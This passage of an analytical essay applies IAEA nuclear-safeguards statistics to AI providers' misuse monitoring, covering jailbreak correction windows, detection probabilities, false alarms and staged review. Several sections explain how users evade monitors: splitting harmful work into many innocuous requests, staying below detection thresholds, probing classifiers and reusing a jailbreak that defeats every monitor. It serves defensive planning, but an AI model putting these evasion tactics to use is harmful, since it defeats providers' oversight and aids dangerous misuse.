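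The model underneath treats safeguards as a cost in time. Suppose a project needs 90 answers and a person can make use of three a day. Without safeguards, collecting the answers takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, spread evenly, the same person needs 90 days and may give up before then. Clymer and colleagues combine the chance of success after a given time with an estimate of how long people are willing to keep trying. The yearly risk is then:

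risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

In the simulation, attempts begin at random times. The universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and from then on everyone progresses as fast as they would without safeguards, keeping the progress they have already made. In the example above, someone who is on day 45 when the jailbreak appears has 45 of the 90 answers and can collect the rest in 15 days instead of 45.

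Clymer and colleagues ran many such simulations and averaged the results. The risk rose quickly after the jailbreak and levelled off at a higher value, crossing the developer's limit after three months. They conclude that a one-month correction period is short enough, because even a developer that could not repair its safeguards would have time to restrict access.

The three months must cover both noticing the jailbreak and correcting the problem. Correction is scheduled to take one month, which leaves about two months for noticing. A developer that took ten weeks to notice would exceed the limit even if it corrected the problem on schedule. The plan therefore includes paid testers who keep attacking the released model and searching for jailbreaks online.

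The result depends on three assumptions about what happens after the jailbreak:

- The model becomes as helpful as it would be without safeguards, but no more helpful than that.
- A person's rate of progress depends only on the chance of success they have reached so far and on the model they are using.
- The jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start.

The first is a deliberate worst case, and assuming that everyone gets the jailbreak on the same day is also pessimistic. The third is optimistic, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and the developer's limit is 0.2 expected successes a year. The risk starts at 0.1 and reaches the limit when the average chance of success rises to 2%. If the jailbreak also doubled the number of attempts, the risk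 would reach the limit even if the chance of success stayed at 1%.

The underlying risk model also assumes that attempts are independent, that a fixed number of them are spread evenly over the year, and that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. In the model, users make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, send a fixed number a day and gain little from sending more, and no one succeeds in less than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues write that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can choose conservative values.

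They also call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say the choice of one month is arbitrary. The three-month figure comes from example settings, not from measurements of a real AI service. A developer would have to rerun the simulation with its own estimates, and repeat this for each new model.

Cochran's objection has a close parallel here. The simulated correction period is a month, but the shortest successful attempt could take just over two weeks. Someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could therefore finish before the developer had corrected anything, and someone already near the end could finish sooner. Clymer and colleagues can accept this because they limit the expected harm from all attempts together, and most attempts take longer. The IAEA can't rely on an average when it watches one state with enough material for a bomb. Neither can a provider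 that finds a dangerous campaign in progress, so it needs a separate, shorter deadline for individual accounts.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover fast-acting threats, which they leave as an open question. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too slow. They add that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

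### What would shorten the clocks

More capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would speed up individual campaigns. In the simulation, the number of useful requests a person can make in a day limits progress. Agents remove that limit and can work through the night. Better advice would also save time that users now lose to failed attempts. With agents, a campaign that would have resembled a protracted diversion of nuclear material can resemble an abrupt one.

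This would also make daily repairs less effective. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and its experts judge that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answered requests a day. Someone whose jailbreak lasts one day would get only three useful answers. But if each request starts an agent on a long task, three may be enough to complete a large part of the project.

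If agents halved the time needed for every stage of an attempt, the simulated risk would cross its limit after roughly six weeks, or sooner if fewer people gave up. With a month set aside for correction, the developer would have about two weeks to notice the jailbreak instead of two months. If agents cut the time to a quarter, the risk would cross the limit after about three weeks, which is less than the month set aside for correction.

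The jailbreak clock would also run faster if a jailbreak were easy to copy or if a program applied it automatically. AI agents could help people search for new jailbreaks and adapt old ones after the provider patches them. The provider can slow this clock by paying people to report jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

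A provider can set its own timeliness goals by estimating the shortest plausible time to harm and subtracting the time it needs to act. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Situation | Time until it is too late | Time needed to act | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with a long project | 60 days | 5 days | 55 days |
| Prepared user who needs a few more answers | 7 days | 5 days | 2 days |
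| New jailbreak spreading among users | 90 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| The same jailbreak when agents halve the time | 45 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Harm possible within an hour of the answer | 1 hour | 5 days | None |

The provider often won't be able to tell the first two situations apart, so it should use the two-day deadline for both. Its automated checks can meet that deadline, but the main difficulty is getting staff to review flagged accounts in time. The provider could also shorten the time needed to act, for example by suspending an account automatically while someone reviews it.

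The IAEA's method of working backwards from the time an adversary needs therefore applies to AI, but its fixed goals do not. A provider should recalculate its deadlines whenever it reviews the amount, and sooner if it learns that users have found a faster way to work.

In the last row of the table, no monitoring deadline can prevent the harm. The provider can still learn about the misuse afterwards, which Gilinsky and his co-author call monitoring. To prevent the harm, it has to block the answer or restrict the capability to people it has checked, much as Cochran would keep the most dangerous materials from states without nuclear weapons.

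## Choosing a detection probability and working out how much to check

Once inspectors know what amount they must detect and how soon, they have to decide how sure they want to be of detecting it. This detection probability determines how many containers they have to check.

When inspectors check only a sample, the detection probability has two parts. The selection probability is the chance that the sample includes at least one item with material missing. The identification probability is the chance that measuring such an item reveals the loss. Inspectors can therefore miss a loss because they did not sample the affected items, however good their instrument is, or because the instrument was not accurate enough to reveal it.

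The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high). The high level is the bottom of the 90–95% range the agency gave in 1983.

Repeated inspections can raise a low chance of detection. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a loss each month, draw a new random sample each time, and the loss stays detectable, the chance that they find it within a year is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. But the chance in the first month is still only 20%, and the timeliness goal for separated plutonium is one month. A state may also have to take several steps to reach a weapon. With an independent 50% chance of detection at each of three steps, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%. A low detection probability can therefore be reasonable for one check among many, but not for the only check on material that a state could use within days.

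### The sample-size formula

Inspectors group similar items together and calculate a sample for each group with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

- n is the number of items to check.
- N is the number of items in the group.
- β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors are willing to accept, so the detection probability they want is 1 − β.
- D is the smallest number of items a state would have to empty to obtain the goal amount. It equals the goal amount divided by the average amount in each item, rounded up.

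If inspectors check n of N items at random, the sample misses any given emptied item with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all D emptied items with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

In a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four containers to obtain the goal amount of one significant quantity (8 kg), so D is 4.

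| Detection probability wanted | β | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 44 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 69 |

The last few percentage points of detection probability require many more checks. Going from 50% to 90% means checking 28 more containers, and going from 90% to 99% means checking another 25. To be certain of finding an empty container, inspectors would have to check 97, because with any fewer, all four empty ones could be among those left unchecked.

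The formula is an approximation because inspectors do not check the same container twice, so each check slightly changes the odds for the rest. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, compares it with an exact method. The approximation works well in the example above. The exact detection probabilities for 6, 16 and 44 containers are 22%, 51% and 91%, and each sample would fall just short of its target with one container fewer.

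The outcome of the dispute over the significant quantity also affects how many containers inspectors must check. If the IAEA lowered its value for plutonium to 4 kg, a state would need only two of these containers. By the same formula, inspectors would then have to check 69 of them instead of 44 to keep a 90% chance of detection.

If the same 200 kg of plutonium were in 1,000 containers of 200 g, a state would have to empty 40 of them. Inspectors would need to check only 56, or under 6% of the store, for the same 90% chance of detection. A violation that takes many separate acts is much easier to catch by sampling, and the case for monitoring AI misuse relies on this.

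### Planning for the diverter's best choice

The formula assumes that the instrument always detects when material is missing from a container it checks. If it does so only 80% of the time, a sample of 44 containers gives a detection probability of about 82% instead of 90%. For this reason, the IAEA warns that inspectors who plan for a given detection probability do not necessarily achieve it.

A state can also make identification harder by taking a little from many items. The sample is then more likely to include an item that has been tampered with, but that item is less likely to look wrong. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) models a hypothetical pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a bundle of 96 fuel pins and contains about 2 kg of plutonium, so a state needs 384 pins,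 or four assemblies' worth, for one significant quantity.

The inspectors in this example make 100 measurements with three instruments. They use the most sensitive, which can detect a single missing pin, on 25 assemblies. They use the second, which detects a loss of about 30% or more of the pins, on 65, and the third, which detects only an empty assembly, on ten. The table shows how the chance of detection depends on what the state does. Joyce and colleagues report the 13% figure, and the other values follow from the same set-up.

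| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Measurements that could reveal it | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The state does best by staying just below the point where the second instrument starts to work. Taking one more pin from each assembly would triple its risk of detection. Averaging the four rows gives a detection probability of 42%, but 13% is the right figure for the plan because that is all a state that understood the plan would face.

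Inspectors therefore have to look for the weakest point, and they may not know where it is. The IAEA has historically assumed that a state takes the same amount from every item it touches, which keeps the mathematics simple. Joyce and colleagues also tested an uneven plan, in which the state takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of another 10, against a sample designed for a 50% chance of detection. The chance of detection was about 91%, so the uneven plan was a bad choice for the state in that case. They estimated this chance by simulating the inspection thousands of times and counting how often it succeeded. An AI provider could do the same for combinations of monitors that are too complicated for a formula.

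### Random and short-notice inspections

Sampling works only if the state cannot predict the sample. If inspectors always measured the containers nearest the door, the state could take plutonium from the containers at the back without being detected.

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. Knowing the date in advance gives a state time to hide missing material by borrowing from another plant or putting dummy items in its place. The agency can counter borrowing by inspecting both plants at the same time.

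Inspectors can also make the dates of their visits unpredictable. Suppose an operator needs ten days to make some undeclared material and remove the traces. If inspectors come on the first of every month, the operator can start on the second and finish before they return. If they make the same 12 visits a year on random days, the chance that at least one falls within those ten days is about 28%. If the traces last 30 days, the chance is about 64%.

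INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) describes short-notice inspections at random dates and times to check declared plants for undeclared work.

A surprise inspection is less useful if the operator can alter the records while the inspectors are on their way. Some plants therefore use a "mailbox", a secure system through which the operator sends the agency a declaration every day, before knowing whether anyone will come to check it. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) proposed this combination for enrichment plants, after about two decades of mailbox declarations at other facilities such as fuel fabrication plants. Fuel plants in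 Japan have used it too, according to *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility*. Planners there set the number of visits partly by how long each item stays at the plant, because inspectors can't check an item that has left.

*A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* gives preliminary estimates that a random schedule could meet set requirements for detection probability and timeliness with less inspection effort and less disturbance to the plant.

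Users can learn to predict an AI provider's checks even if the provider doesn't announce them. If the same classifier scores every request the same way, someone can try different wordings and see which ones lead to a refusal or a ban. The Redwood Research essay suggests two kinds of randomness. First, the provider could run a random selection of its monitors on each request, or hide random parts of the text from a monitor, so that a wording that worked once may not work again. Second, its staff could read some requests chosen at random, including at least a few from every user, even if the monitors scored them as harmless.

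### The same calculation for an AI service

The IAEA's main difficulty is selection. A provider that runs its monitors on every request has almost no trouble with selection, so its main difficulty is identification. Its human reviewers still see only a sample, usually the requests that the monitors rate as most suspicious.

Let p be the chance that the provider catches a given harmful request, and k the number of harmful requests in a campaign. If each request has the same chance and the outcomes are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^k, and the detection probability is:

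1 − (1 − p)^k

The IAEA's formula uses the same reasoning. The chance of catching a request corresponds to the share of containers checked, and the number of requests corresponds to the number of emptied containers.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris use this calculation to argue that a provider can manage with unreliable monitors. They suppose that a dangerous biological project needs 100 requests, that staff can read the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests, and that a competent adversary's harmful request has a 5% chance of being among them. The provider then has a 99.4% chance of catching the adversary before the last request.

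The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 requests. The table keeps p at 5% and varies k. The last column gives the p a provider would need for a 90% chance of detection.

| Harmful requests in the campaign | Detection probability if p is 5% | p needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 79% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 23% | 37% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% |

About one in five campaigns of 30 requests escapes detection, as do most campaigns of five requests. Thirty is the upper end of the range that Greenblatt and Shlegeris mention in their footnote on very good answers. A provider that quotes a 99.4% detection probability should state the number of requests per campaign (k) it assumed.

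The deadline also reduces the number of requests that count towards detection, because catching a user near the end of a campaign may be too late. If a user sends ten harmful requests a day for ten days and staff need five days to act, only the first 50 requests count. The chance of catching the user in time is then 92%, so the five-day response time raises the share of campaigns that succeed from 0.6% to about 8%.

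A user can choose how to divide up the work, much as the state in the spent fuel example can choose how many pins to take from each assembly. In an invented example, a user might send ten blunt requests with a 30% chance of being caught each time, 100 more careful ones with a 5% chance, or 400 that look almost innocent with a 0.2% chance. The provider would detect these campaigns with probabilities of 97%, 99.4% and 55% respectively. Sending more requests can lower the user's overall risk, because p, the chance of being caught on each request, can fall faster than k, the number of requests, rises. If all three routes lead to the same help, the provider's detection probability is 55%, because the user can choose the third.

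### When one method defeats every monitor

All of these results assume that the requests are independent. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because a user who finds a disguise that works will keep using it.

The IAEA distinguishes between random and systematic error in inspectors' measurements. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks if inspectors average many measurements. Systematic error stays the same each time. If a scale reads 1% too high, weighing a container a hundred times will not reveal the error. Inspectors can estimate it only by weighing an object whose weight they already know.

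For an AI service, let c be the share of campaigns that use a method that defeats every monitor. The detection probability becomes:

(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

If c is 10%, a campaign of 100 requests has a detection probability of 0.9 × 99.4%, or about 89%. With 1,000 requests it is 90%, and further requests don't raise it. Better monitoring of single requests barely helps either. If the provider doubled p to 10%, the probability for 100 requests would rise only to just under 90%.

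A milder kind of dependence, in which some adversaries are harder to catch than others, also lowers the overall chance of detection. Suppose the provider catches 5% of harmful requests on average, but half of its adversaries are careless and face a 9.5% chance per request, while the other half are skilled and face 0.5%. Over 100 requests, the provider catches practically all of the careless adversaries but only 39% of the skilled ones, or about 70% overall. It would catch 99.4% if every request had an independent 5% chance of detection, so the rate falls well short even though no one has a perfect disguise. Those who escape are almost all skilled, and probably more dangerous.

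Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that their scheme fails if a user can jailbreak the main model and get past the monitors consistently. They hope this will be very hard, because the provider bans anyone it catches, which leaves little opportunity to experiment. The argument is stronger where the provider checks identities and a ban is hard to evade, but weaker if people can practise elsewhere. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would let their own test teams develop attacks on open models and other companies' services, in the hope that the attacks transfer, and a real adversary could try the same.

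Their other proposed defence is to vary the monitors by building them from different underlying models, training them on different examples, and having some read only the user's request and others only the model's answer. A user who disguises the purpose of a question may still get an answer that looks just as dangerous. Ten monitors that all miss the same misuse are no better than one, so a provider should count only those that fail for different reasons.

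Random human audits help because a disguise built to fool the monitors doesn't affect which requests staff pick. If staff read a random 1% of requests and recognise half of the harmful ones they see, each harmful request faces an extra 0.5% chance of being caught. Over 100 harmful requests, the chance of catching at least one this way is 39%, even if the user defeats every monitor. In the example with c at 10%, the overall detection probability would rise from 89% to about 94%. The workload is considerable, since staff at a service with a million requests a day would have to read 10,000 of them. A provider could limit these audits to a sensitive field such as virology. It could also have another AI model do them, but that model might share the monitors' blind spot.

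The 10% is an illustration, and a provider would have to estimate c for its own service. Tests of single requests cannot reveal it, because if monitors catch 5% of test requests, every tester could face the same risk, or a few testers could account for all the catches while the rest are never caught. Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose a better test, in which several teams of biology and AI experts each try to make around 50 varied harmful requests without getting caught.

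### Many attackers at once

The calculation so far covers one campaign. A provider also has to ask how likely it is that every campaign fails, which depends on how many campaigns there are.

If 200 people run independent campaigns and the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching each of them, the chance that it catches them all is 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 30%. The expected number of escapes is 1.2. There is about a 70% chance that at least one person escapes, so the provider cannot promise to catch everyone. Most people who get the help they want will still fail for other reasons, so an escape usually won't lead to disaster.

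The IAEA has an easier task than anyone trying to detect AI misuse. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 191 states in 2025. That is an average of about 16 per state, though a state with little nuclear material gets far fewer. The IAEA says it visited more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. It knows which states it has to check, and few of them are likely to be diverting material at any one time. If two states were diverting material and the agency had a 90% chance of detecting each, there would be a 19% chance that at least one escaped detection. If 200 AI misuse campaigns each had the same 90% chance of being detected, about 20 would escape.

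Unlike the IAEA, which has a list of treaty signatories, an AI provider does not know how many adversaries it has. If one in a million users ran a misuse campaign, a service with 100 million users would face 100 campaigns. The number of users both determined and competent enough to matter is probably much smaller.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise the objection about 200 attackers themselves. They answer that a provider could adopt a rule that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build a biological weapon with the provider's models, the provider must either shut down the service for biology or make its monitoring much more reliable. Under their assumptions, attempts that arrive one after another would trigger the rule at about the fourth, and the chance that any of the first four had escaped detection is only about 2%.

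The rule depends on the monitors it is meant to back up. Campaigns that defeat every monitor lead to no investigations, so the count can stay at zero while people misuse the model undetected. The rule also works less well if many campaigns start together, for example after somebody publishes a jailbreak, because the model may have already given harmful help before the fourth investigation opens. A provider could add a second trigger that does not rely on its own monitors, such as a successful attack by a test team or a report from the police about a user the provider had missed.

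Independent failures are easier to fix than shared ones. To have a 90% chance of catching all 200 campaigns, the provider would need a 99.95% chance of catching each one. With 100 requests per campaign, it could do this by raising p from 5% to about 7.3%. But if 10% of campaigns use a method that defeats every monitor, about 20 of the 200 escape whatever p is. If those campaigns all use the same jailbreak, the provider may go from almost no escapes to many within a few days.

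### Choosing a target

A provider could copy the IAEA's 90%, but that figure suits a body that watches a short list of states. It makes more sense to start from the number of escapes the provider is prepared to accept. The share of campaigns that may escape is then:

β = escapes accepted per year ÷ campaigns expected per year

If the provider accepts one undetected campaign in ten years, or 0.1 a year, and expects two campaigns a year, it can miss 5% of them (β). It therefore needs a detection probability of 95%, which is within the IAEA's 1983 range. With 20 campaigns a year it needs 99.5%, and with 200 it needs 99.95%.

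With a target of 99.95%, no more than one campaign in 2,000 may use a method that defeats every monitor, and a provider could not establish that with a few dozen tests. The provider would do better to reduce the number of people who can attempt a campaign. If identity checks on the most dangerous biological capabilities cut the expected campaigns from 200 a year to 20, the required detection probability falls from 99.95% to 99.5%, because a tenfold cut in campaigns reduces escapes as much as a tenfold cut in the monitors' miss rate.

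## Choosing a false alarm rate and investigating alarms

An inspector can always catch more violations by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, so a detection probability means little without a false alarm probability, α, the last of SAGSI's four parameters.

False alarms are a minor problem at plants that only store or use whole items, such as fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count the items and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. They are a bigger problem at bulk-handling plants, which process uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas. Some of the material sticks to the equipment and some leaves in waste, which adds to the measurement error, so the MUF is almost never exactly zero even when no one has diverted any material.

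### The test on material unaccounted for

Inspectors start by assuming that nobody has taken anything. They combine the errors of all the measurements in the material balance into one standard deviation, σ, which shows how far the MUF typically differs from zero by chance. They then investigate if the MUF exceeds a threshold set at a multiple of σ. The IAEA glossary describes limits of two or three σ. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing has been taken, the MUF will exceed 2.33σ in 1% of balances, so that threshold gives an α of 1%.

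The plant in the earlier example had a MUF of 2 kg. If σ is 3 kg, the threshold is 7 kg, so inspectors have no statistical reason to suspect a loss.

The IAEA chooses the false alarm rate, α, before it runs the test and generally keeps it at about 1%, because it has to investigate every alarm. If it closed one material balance a year at each of 25 plants, an α of 1% would produce a false alarm about once every four years. At 5%, the ceiling the IAEA gave in 1983, it would produce more than one a year, and each might cast suspicion on a government that had done nothing wrong.

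A low α makes real losses harder to detect. For a 90% chance of detection, a loss has to push the MUF so far past the threshold that measurement error brings it back below only 10% of the time. This takes another 1.28σ:

smallest reliably detectable loss = (2.33 + 1.28) × σ ≈ 3.6σ

Inspectors need a σ of about 2.2 kg or less to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium this reliably. The table shows how the result changes with α. The last column is for a hypothetical plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a σ of 80 kg, or 1% of that amount.

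| α | Alarm threshold | Loss detected with 90% probability | Largest σ that allows detection of 8 kg | Detectable loss at the large plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | 2.9σ | 2.7 kg | 234 kg |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 3.6σ | 2.2 kg | 289 kg |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 4.4σ | 1.8 kg | 350 kg |

At an α of 1%, the large plant could lose about 36 significant quantities before inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing from the yearly accounts. If it lost 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be 1.3%, barely more than the 1% chance when nothing is missing. To have a 90% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, inspectors would have to accept false alarms on 88% of the balances where nothing was missing.

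The only real remedy within the yearly accounts is a smaller σ. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, and 0.5% at factories that make plutonium fuel. At those rates, the yearly test can reliably detect the loss of 8 kg only if a reprocessing plant handles no more than about 220 kg of plutonium a year, or a fuel factory no more than about 440 kg. The agency derived these error rates from operating experience in the 1970s, and its 2022 glossary still uses them.

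A state that knows σ can divert an amount of material small enough to pass for measurement error while keeping truthful records. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". The state can also overstate how much material went into waste, which makes the MUF smaller. To detect falsified records, inspectors test whether their own measurements differ from the operator's by more than chance would explain.

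*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA acknowledged it could not reach 90–95% detection of one significant quantity at such plants. It adopted a looser accounting goal based on what its measurements could detect. For a reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the goal was to detect 246 kg of missing plutonium with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate. An AI provider should base its detection goal on how much misuse would be dangerous, even if its monitors cannot meet that goal, and publish the shortfall.

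### What happened at real plants

Japan cooperates closely with the IAEA, yet its plants have had some of the best-known accounting gaps. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai that opened in 1988, powder stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. By 1994, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument for measuring the trapped powder without taking the cabinets apart, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken a significant quantity.

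The agency wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the contents directly. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the operator refused until a Washington campaign group publicized the discrepancy. The operator then shut the factory and spent $100 million removing and replacing old gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, though still above one significant quantity. Even partly resolving the alarm took more than two years, while the timeliness goal for this material was one month.

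The older reprocessing plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977, had a larger gap. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming spent fuel should have contained, a difference of nearly 3% over its lifetime. A few months later, Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because waste and spent fuel are among the hardest materials to measure.

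Rokkasho, a much larger reprocessing plant in northern Japan, is designed to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, like the hypothetical plant above. The IAEA helped plan its safeguards from the design stage, but the former head of that project acknowledged in 2006 that the system could not come close to detecting the loss of one significant quantity, even with an error of 0.7–0.8%. At 0.7%, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 200 kg. This cannot yet be checked against a full commercial record because Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

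The best test of the accounts was an accident at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, where a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, onto the floor of a sealed cell. The accounting staff noticed an anomaly before any leak detector did, but only eight months after the leak began, and the plant took another month to find the leak. THORP was under the European Union's safeguards, which have the same one-month deadline. The accounts revealed a very large loss, but far too late to stop a state from using the material if it had been diverted.

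None of these gaps is known to have been a diversion. Kuperman and colleagues want governments to stop building such plants until safeguards improve, because nobody could rule out a diversion in time. Cochran similarly estimates, from the size of the errors, that a state with a large reprocessing plant could take one significant quantity undetected in about a month.

### More frequent accounts, seals and cameras

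In near-real-time accounting, a plant closes its accounts about once a week instead of once a year, so each balance covers less material and σ is smaller. If the large plant runs for 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg of plutonium a week. An error of 1% is then 1.6 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect an abrupt loss of about 5.8 kg.

More tests also mean more false alarms. With an α of 1% in each of 50 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 40%. To bring that chance back to 1%, inspectors would have to raise the weekly threshold to about 3.5σ, which would raise the smallest reliably detectable loss to 7.7 kg, just under the significant quantity.

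A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator cannot stop and clean out the equipment for every check. It has to measure material moving through the process, which is less accurate. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6% for one such system at Rokkasho. If 50 kg of plutonium were in the equipment, a 6% error would be 3 kg, which by itself exceeds the 2.2 kg limit.

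Weekly accounts also do little to detect protracted diversion. A state that took 8 kg evenly over the year would remove 160 g a week, a tenth of the weekly σ. Inspectors could add the weekly results together, but any systematic error would add up as well.

The IAEA therefore relies increasingly on seals and cameras. Some reprocessing plants have seals on the tanks that hold plutonium solution, and cameras that follow spent fuel from the storage pond to the machine that chops it up. Neither depends on how accurately the plant can measure its plutonium. But much of a reprocessing plant is a maze of pipes, valves and pumps that cameras and seals cannot cover, so Kuperman and colleagues think they can supplement accounting but not replace it.

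When the content of the requests does not show whether misuse occurred, an AI provider can also use other evidence, such as a false identity or a group of linked accounts.

### The base-rate problem

The IAEA can tolerate an α of 1% because it tests a small number of plants. An AI provider applies its test to every user. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 are serious attackers, and its detector judges whole accounts with 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms. In a week it flags:

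- 100 × 90% = 90 attackers
- about 1.2 billion × 0.1% = 1.2 million innocent users

Only about one in 13,000 flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. The detector is still informative, since it is 900 times as likely to flag a given attacker as a given innocent user. But attackers are so rare that almost every alarm is false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

With the IAEA's α of 1%, the same service would flag 12 million innocent people. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to attackers, α would have to be about one in 13 million. Raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% would barely change that share, because it would catch only nine more attackers. Cutting α from 0.1% to 0.01% would keep more than a million innocent users from being flagged.

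Providers usually measure false alarms per request, which makes them look rarer than they are per user. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests and someone sends 100 requests a week, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 5%. A provider that flagged every account with one block would flag tens of millions of people. If the errors were independent, requiring two blocks in a week would reduce the share of users wrongly flagged to about 0.12%.

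A classifier's false alarms are correlated, because it tends to make the same mistake about the same people. Someone who plans holidays with an AI model may never trigger a biology classifier, while a virologist may trigger it every day. The false alarm rate can therefore be low on average but very high for the scientists who have the most to gain from the model.

### Reviewing alarms in stages

A provider cannot ban 1.2 million people a week to stop 90, and it cannot have staff read all their accounts, which would take 10,000 full-time reviewers at 20 minutes per account. It can use a quick check to decide which accounts get a more thorough one. Similarly, when IAEA inspectors find a suspicious item in a sample, they draw up a follow-up sample.

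The table continues the example with invented error rates.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent users remaining | Work at this stage per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector flags accounts | 90 | 1,200,000 | Runs on every account |
| AI model reads the account's history; passes on 95% of attackers and 1% of others | 86 | 12,000 | 1.2 million automated reviews |
| Trained reviewer spends 20 minutes; passes on 95% and 2% | 81 | 240 | About 100 full-time staff |
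| Specialist investigates for a day; confirms 95% and 5% | 77 | 12 | About 64 full-time staff |

At $60 an hour, the staff would cost about $21 million a year. If automated reviews cost 10 cents each, they would add about $6 million. A large company could afford this. A small company with the same α per user would have fewer accounts to review but also less expertise.

Each stage also misses some attackers, so the overall detection probability falls from 90% to 77%. A provider that publishes the detector's 90% as its detection probability overstates what the whole system achieves. The stages take time as well, and the deadline for a prepared user may leave only two days for all of them.

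The table assumes that errors at each stage are independent. But if the detector flags a vaccine researcher's questions as dangerous, the AI reviewer probably will too, so more innocent users would reach the specialists than the table shows. A later stage helps most when it uses information the earlier stages didn't have, such as the user's employer or publications.

Developers already run the automated part of the process in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude models in which a first check that takes little computing examines every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system adds 3.5% to computing costs, compared with 150% for an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange. This saves money mainly because false alarms in the first check are acceptable, since they only lead to a second automated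 check that the user never notices.

This suggests that a provider should set α separately for each stage, according to the consequences of a false alarm there. In the example, the AI model reads about 13,000 histories for every attacker among them, at a cost of roughly $1,300. Having staff read the same histories would cost about $270,000. After the AI review, staff read only about 140 accounts per attacker, at a cost of $2,800. The first α can therefore be relatively high, but the last one has to be very low, because an innocent person may lose their account after a false alarm at that stage, and twelve people a week is more than 600 a year.

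### Separate services and verified access

A provider can also change the base rate by moving high-risk biology to a separate service. The general model would refuse such requests, and only users who had verified their identity could use the specialised one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were proposing a separate biology service of this kind when they suggested that staff read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. On a general service with a billion requests a day, 0.1% would be a million requests a day.

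Suppose the biology service has 500,000 verified users, and 20 of the 100 attackers get in. With the same detector, the provider would flag 18 attackers and 500 innocent users, so one alarm in 29 would be genuine. The detector would probably do worse on this service, since all its users ask about biology. But even at an α of 1%, one alarm in about 280 would be genuine, compared with one in 13,000 on the general service. The 80 attackers who don't get in would have to manage without the service's help or find it elsewhere.

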